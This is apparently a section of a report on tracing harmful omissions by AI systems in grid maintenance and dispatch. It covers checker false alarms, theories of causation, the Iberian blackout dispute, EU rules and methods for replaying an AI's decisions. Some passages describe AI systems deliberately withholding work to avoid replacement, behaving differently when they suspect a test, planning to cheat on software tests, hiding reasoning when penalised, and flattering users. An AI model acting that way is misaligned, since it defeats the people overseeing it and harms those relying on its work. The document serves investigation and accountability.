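When omissions are rare, most alarms will be false even if the checker is good. Suppose an AI scheduler makes 10,000 decisions, of which ten are harmful omissions. A checker flags nine of these, but also 2% of the sound decisions, or about 200. Only about one alarm in 23 is real, and staff who have investigated 20 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next.

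NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke, so nobody could investigate every apparent skip by hand. Its analysts have instead looked for what causes the method's false alarms. They found that plants helping to steady the frequency had a strong effect, and NESO changed the method to allow for them. Limits on how fast plants can change their output had no measurable effect.

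Each exclusion makes the remaining alarms more believable, but the check no longer catches real mistakes among the excluded actions. A utility should probably accept more false alarms when missing an action could black out a city than when it would waste a few pounds.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

A second system adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example of 5,000 transformers, the AI ranking missed four of the 40 faulty ones. If a second system also missed one fault in ten, but independently, it would miss 0.4 of those four on average. If both systems learned from the same inspection records, the second might miss three or all four. The tests of language models described earlier suggest that buying the second system from another company does not guarantee that its mistakes will be independent.

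Separate calculations can miss the same error if they rely on the same data. LCP Delta (2025) independently recalculated what skips had cost, but assumed that the prices and volumes it received from NESO, and NESO's classification of them, were correct. The recalculation could therefore find errors in NESO's arithmetic but not in its records. Similarly, two AI systems that read the same faulty sensor could both wrongly conclude that no action is needed.

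The best checker may therefore be much simpler than the AI system. A few lines of conventional software could compare the laboratory's results with the open work orders every night and report any bad result without a work order. This would have caught the oil-test scheduler's omission by the next morning, and an engineer could read the whole program to make sure it worked. It would not help with decisions that require judgement, such as which of two damaged lines to repair first.

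## How can a harmful omission be traced to its cause?

Once someone notices that a work order is missing, an investigator has to establish whether issuing it would have prevented the damage, whose task it was, and why nobody did it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Engineers might prove that a work order in March would have saved the transformer without knowing whether the scheduler or a person was responsible for issuing it, or whether the scheduler had ever received the oil result.

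### Did the missing action make the difference?

Investigators usually apply a counterfactual test, asking what would have happened if someone had acted. If a district that lost power would have kept it, the omission made a difference. Engineers applied this test when they simulated the Ohio and Spanish blackouts.

A harmful omission is hard to trace to its cause because countless people also failed to act. For example, the city from the start of this report needs 180 megawatts from three lines that can each carry 100. One line fails at 2:00. An AI dispatcher should order a cut in demand to 100 megawatts, but it does nothing. At 2:40 a second line fails, a relay disconnects the overloaded third line, and the city loses power.

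If the dispatcher had ordered the cut, most of the city would have kept its power. Suppose a steelworks in the city uses 80 megawatts. If its manager had happened to shut the furnaces at two o'clock, demand would have fallen to 100 megawatts and the lights would also have stayed on. The counterfactual test therefore doesn't distinguish between the dispatcher and the steelworks.

The test can also clear everyone. Suppose the dispatcher sends no order, the switch needed to carry it out has jammed because nobody maintained it, and the city loses power. Correcting either omission alone would not have prevented the blackout, so under the test neither counts as a cause. A court in Alabama faced the same problem in 1928, after a company rented a car with bad brakes to a driver who never tried to use them.

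### Are omissions causes at all?

*Causation by Omission* (McGrath, 2005) argues that a failure to act causes harm only if it would have been normal for that person or thing to act and prevent the harm. What is normal depends on moral duties, but also on functions, such as an alarm clock's function of ringing at the set time. On this view, an AI dispatcher can cause a blackout by omission even if it has no moral duties. A steelworks that could have prevented the blackout by cutting its demand did not cause it, unless it had agreed to make such cuts in emergencies.

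The main objection is that this makes causation depend on paperwork. If the utility had moved the task from the dispatcher to an engineer the night before, the dispatcher's inaction would no longer be a cause, although nothing physical had changed.

Helen Beebee's *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) denies that omissions are causes, because causation relates events and an omission is the absence of an event. On this view, the line faults and the overload caused the blackout. The dispatcher's inaction still helps explain it, because an order would have kept the lights on and explanations can include facts that are not causes. People single out the dispatcher over the steelworks because they blame the dispatcher, and blame is separate from causation.

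Beebee's view avoids counting countless trivial absences as causes, but it has trouble with ordinary causes that work by taking something away. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that many causes work this way. When a relay opens, for example, the lamps go out because current stops reaching them. If absences can't be causes or effects, it is hard to say that opening the relay made the lamps go out.

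In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock treat causation as a matter of degree. They imagine worlds in which a possible cause is different and rank those worlds by how normal they are. A dispatcher that follows its rules is more normal than one that does nothing, so its failure to act ranks high as a cause. It is less normal for a steelworks to shut down for no reason than to keep running, so the steelworks' failure to shut down ranks low or does not count as a cause at all.

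The method also handles the jammed switch, because it lets the investigator change other conditions. A world with both an order and a working switch is normal, and in that world the order matters, so both omissions count as causes. The weak point is the ranking, because investigators who disagree about what is normal could get different answers.

| Approach | The dispatcher ordered no cut | The steelworks kept running |
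|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test alone | A cause | A cause |
| McGrath | A cause, because ordering cuts was its function | Not a cause |
| Beebee | Not a cause, but part of the explanation | Not a cause, and rarely worth mentioning |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | A strong cause | A weak cause or none |

Investigators usually don't need to settle this dispute, because the philosophers on every side could accept the same simulation of the grid. But nobody can distinguish the dispatcher's role from the steelworks' without saying what each was supposed to do.

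### Whose task was it in Spain?

The parties involved in the Iberian blackout largely agree that rising voltage caused one plant after another to disconnect, but they disagree about whose job it was to stop it.

Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. It had scheduled the day's plants on the assumption that all of them would comply. Beatriz Corredor, president of its parent company Redeia, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the blackout would not have happened if the generators had met their obligations. She added that one more plant would not have prevented the blackout while those breaches continued (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

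AELEC, an association of utilities that includes Iberdrola and Endesa, blames the scheduling. Its president, Marina Serrano, told the inquiry that Red Eléctrica had judged ten conventional units necessary for safe operation. When one in the south became unavailable, Red Eléctrica chose not to replace it, although others nearby could have run. According to the June 2026 transcript (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), she also said that just before the collapse, the conventional units in the south could absorb about as much more reactive power as three large reactors, while Red Eléctrica still had up to 18 reactors of its own there. A study that AELEC commissioned from the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2025) also pointed to scarce and unevenly spread conventional generation and to last-minute switching on the grid.

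The Spanish government's inquiry criticised both sides. It found that the grid had too little voltage control that day and that nearly all the plants meant to provide it fell short, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). AELEC replied that it had evidence that its members had complied. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) quotes the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, as saying that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return. Giorgi (2025), in *Red Eléctrica and the Government at odds*, found that the inquiry's report and Red Eléctrica's gave different weight to operational errors. Corredor's claim that every official report ruled out scheduling as a factor is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding that the grid had too little voltage control.

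In April 2026 Cani Fernández, president of the regulator CNMC, repeated to parliament that the existing rules were sufficient (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). UKERC, however, counts the lack of a duty on renewable plants as a failure. CNMC first asked Red Eléctrica for a proposal in June 2020 and approved the new procedure five years later. Fernández denied that CNMC had set the procedure aside, and said it ran a pilot project first because generators had objected that they lacked the necessary capabilities.

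Each party has an interest in its own account:

| Party | The omission it emphasises | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Red Eléctrica | Generators did not absorb the reactive power they owed | It faces a charge of a very serious infringement |
| AELEC | Red Eléctrica did not schedule enough plants or act early enough | Its members face charges too |
| The government | Both of these | It sets energy policy, and the state owns a fifth of Redeia |
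| CNMC | Companies did not follow rules that were sufficient | It approves those rules |

### Why a simulation cannot settle the dispute

Both sides cite the European expert panel's simulations, and both could be right. Suppose the south needed plants and reactors to absorb another 1,000 megavars, and the scheduled plants were required to absorb all of that but absorbed only 500. A tenth plant, required to absorb 150, would have absorbed 75 at the same rate.

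With the extra plant, the total would have been 575 megavars, which is still too little. If every scheduled plant had complied, the total would have been 1,000 and the grid would have survived, which supports Red Eléctrica. The grid would also have survived if Red Eléctrica's operators had connected four more 150-megavar reactors in time, because the total would have been 1,100 even with the plants' poor performance. These invented figures show how two omissions by different parties can both pass the counterfactual test. The result depends on which party's behaviour the engineer changes while keeping the other's fixed.

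The main question is whether Red Eléctrica had a duty to plan for plants that broke the rules. Corredor argues that the operator's legal role as guarantor of supply does not mean it acts alone, since every company on the grid also has duties. That is reasonable, but the N-1 rule already requires operators to plan for the loss of a component, whether or not its owner is at fault. However, the rule does not cover many plants underperforming together. Those plants shared a reason to underperform, because Spain neither paid them for compliance nor penalised them for failure.

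What the operator could see also matters. According to pv magazine, control-room staff could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators supplied. Corredor says Red Eléctrica sent its voltage data to CNMC, whose job was to check compliance afterwards. If so, each had part of what was needed to discover that the plants were falling short.

Shared equipment also makes a harmful omission harder to trace. Several producers may use the same transformer and line to reach the main grid, and in March CNMC (2026) recommended a precise division of responsibility in such cases. Utilities that share an AI system would also need to divide responsibility precisely.

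### Where the Spanish cases stand

ENTSO-E states that its expert panel's report does not allocate or imply liability, which is a matter for the national authorities. Even so, pv magazine described the report as distributing responsibility among the operator, the generators and the rules. Readers can easily mistake a technical list of missing actions for a finding of blame.

CNMC began formal proceedings on 17 April 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the first batch included a case against Red Eléctrica and 19 over power plants. Corredor said there were 65 cases by 18 May and complained that the charge against Red Eléctrica was too vague to answer.

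Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the Spanish regulator CNMC expected to close about fifty blackout cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. On 3 December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that CNMC had calculated its first proposed penalties, all for minor infringements. Only three cases had begun as very serious, including those against Redeia and Iberdrola. The maximum fine for a minor infringement is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

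The cases could all end without establishing who caused the blackout. CNMC (2026) said when it announced further proceedings in April that the proceedings did not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies concerned, and that some covered conduct on other days. A plant could therefore be fined for a breach that had no effect on 28 April. Another party could have contributed substantially to the blackout without breaking any rule.

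CNMC also looked at omissions after the collapse. It judged the restoration of power swift and effective, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. But some power stations in the emergency plans were unavailable when operators needed them, and nobody had ever tested the whole process.

### Records that nobody kept

Investigators in Spain also lacked evidence. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) reports that the expert panel needed five months and around 150 formal requests to collect its data, and that some data did not exist, particularly for small units such as rooftop solar panels.

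WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel, which could not identify why some plants disconnected before the blackout because their owners said they had no fault recordings. The order of many events was also uncertain, because they happened close together and the clocks were badly synchronised. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether a relay correctly disconnected a plant or disconnected one that should have stayed on.

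Confidentiality was another obstacle. Corredor told the inquiry that investigators had asked 67 companies for permission to publish data under their names, and that only Red Eléctrica had agreed. One deputy compared this to an air accident in which the airline kept the flight recorder. Red Eléctrica has since proposed a procedure that would specify what companies must hand over after a serious incident.

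### Why did the AI system not act?

Even a complete record of what happened on the grid would not explain why an AI system did nothing. The system may have been unable to do the task, received unclear instructions, or deliberately withheld the work.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to look for a chain of causes. These causes are of three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action.

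The types often combine. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice, but sometimes it reaches its limit on database requests and gives generic advice instead. The oil-test scheduler might fail in the same way. A request limit stops it from opening one laboratory report (context), the scaffolding passes on a blank without a warning (system), and the model takes the blank to mean that nothing is wrong (cognition). A single error message could prevent this failure and would be faster to add than retraining the model.

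To trace a harmful omission, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools it uses. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material, because companies contribute voluntarily and much of it is sensitive. Even the developer may struggle to find the cause. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI concluded that the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

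### Replaying the decision

The most direct way to study why an AI system did not act is to run it again under the same conditions. For the scheduler, investigators would need the exact oil result, everything else the model had read, its instructions and settings, the model version, and the scaffolding. They would then rerun the scheduler, disconnected from the real work-order system.

One replay proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the investigators run 100 replays. If the scheduler raises the work order in 97, it was able to do the job, and either the March omission was a rare failure or the saved inputs differ from what it received at the time. If it raises the order in only four, something in the model or its inputs reliably leads to the omission.

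To find out what that is, the investigators can change one thing at a time. They might convert the laboratory report to a simpler format, state the rule more clearly, or ask the model directly whether the reading exceeds the limit. The likely results are:

| Test | Inability | Unclear instructions | Deliberate withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the original inputs | Usually fails | Fails often or varies | Fails often or varies |
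| Replay with a clearer rule | Still fails | Usually succeeds | Could go either way |
| Direct question about the reading | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, or a false one |
| Same task with different stakes | Little change | Little change | Results follow the stakes |

A replay also has to use the same version of the model. If the supplier has replaced or withdrawn it, the investigators will learn how a different system behaves. A utility could require its supplier to keep old versions available, though this would cost money.

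### Changing the stakes

Deliberate withholding serves some aim, so it should become more or less common when the aim changes. Investigators can test this by giving the model tasks that are identical except for what it stands to gain or lose.

Suppose the utility would, according to a memo in the scheduler's files, replace the software if it raised many more work orders that year. The investigators run the task 200 times with the memo and 200 times without it. The scheduler raises the order in 150 runs with the memo and 196 without. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

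The memo's effect might still have an innocent explanation. The memo made the input longer, which could have distracted the model, or the model could have read it as an instruction to raise fewer orders. The investigators should try an irrelevant memo of the same length, and another saying that the utility will replace the software if it raises too few orders. If the number of work orders changes in whichever direction avoids replacement, the evidence that the model is withholding them is much stronger.

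Even then, the experiment shows only what the model does when its input includes such a memo. To explain the omission in March, the investigators would have to find the memo, or something like it, among the model's inputs from that month.

Good behaviour in a replay is weak evidence that the system was not at fault, because a model may change its behaviour if it takes the replay for a test. Some of Google's models have done this even in real conversations.

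A model's chain of thought may help show why it failed to act. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text showed that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. But the same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide what it is doing. Incriminating reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but its absence does little to rule out a deliberate omission.

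### Why one case rarely proves intent

Mistakes are probably much more common than deliberate withholding, so a single omission is usually a mistake. Suppose one scheduler in 1,000 would deliberately ignore a certain type of bad result, and the others miss 2% of such results by accident. If 100,000 schedulers each receive one such result, 100 ignore it deliberately and 1,998 miss it by accident, so only about 5% of the missing work orders were withheld deliberately.

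If accidents are independent, a second missed result by the same scheduler raises the chance that it is missing them deliberately to 71%. But accidents may share a cause. A scheduler that cannot read one laboratory's reports will miss every bad result from that laboratory, so a second omission adds almost no evidence of intent. A pattern that incompetence would not produce is stronger evidence, such as a scheduler missing results only when raising an order would count against it.

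A utility can take the scheduler off the task without such proof, as soon as replays show that it often fails. Intent matters more when the utility decides whether to trust the same model with other work, because a narrow inability might affect only oil tests.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes investigators do not know whose AI agent was involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent did but not which account was running it, while the company that hosts the model has records of the account but cannot see what the agent did elsewhere. When an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the source became clear only after the two companies connected their separate investigations.

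The researchers propose a method with four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police, places a distinctive marker in something the agent is about to read. It could be an unusual reference code in a message.
2. The body notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks the hosting company to search its logs for the marker within that short period.
4. The company finds the matching session and the account behind it.

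To counter operators who try to remove such codes, the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. An agent that removes these markers loses information it needs for its task. The method does not cover models that people run on their own computers.

It also starts from something the agent visibly did, and an omission may offer nothing to start from. But a utility could adapt the idea to narrow down where a result went missing. It could send a marked oil result through the normal channels and ask the hosting company to look for the mark in its logs. If the mark is there, the result reached the model and the failure came later. If not, the result was lost on the way or never sent.

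### When failing to act creates liability

Courts generally hold someone liable for an omission only if that person had a duty to act. The duty can come from a statute, a contract, a role the person has taken on or a danger the person has created. Spain's criminal code, for example, treats an omission like an action if the person had a specific legal or contractual duty to act or had created the risk. A power company is responsible for maintaining its own lines, which is why PG&E could face manslaughter charges over a worn hook.

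The ability to help does not always create a legal duty to help. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a flood broke a sea wall in England, and a public board took 178 days over a repair that should have taken about 14. The House of Lords decided that the board owed the landowner no damages because it had the power to repair the wall but no duty to do so, and its slow work had not made the flood any worse.

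Courts may also limit liability because a blackout has so many victims. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant sued the power company, Consolidated Edison, after falling on dark stairs during New York's 1977 blackout. Another court had already found the company grossly negligent, but the tenant's claim against it failed because the landlord held the contract for electricity in the shared parts of the building. New York's highest court feared that a wider duty would expose the company to almost unlimited claims.

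An AI system cannot owe a legal duty, so a claim has to be against a company or a person. New EU rules on defective products will make some claims easier. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, an injured person does not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

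These rules cover death, injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses, so airlines could not use them to recover the money they lose when an airport closes. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A maintenance scheduler is a less clear case, because it might only organise work, but its failure could endanger people.

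High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. A system already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

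The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. They must also investigate, and they may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes without first telling the authorities. This should help preserve the version of the model that investigators need for replays.

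The Act lists what logs must contain for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, but it has no such list for infrastructure systems. A scheduler's log might therefore include every work order it raised and still leave out the results it read but did not act on, which investigators would also need to trace an omission.

Six months is also a short time to keep maintenance logs. The transformer in the invented example failed five months after its bad oil test, so the log would probably still exist if investigators asked for it promptly. At North Hyde, more than six years passed between the bad reading and the fire. If an AI system had handled that reading and the utility had kept its logs for only the minimum period, the record of the decision would have been gone by early 2019.
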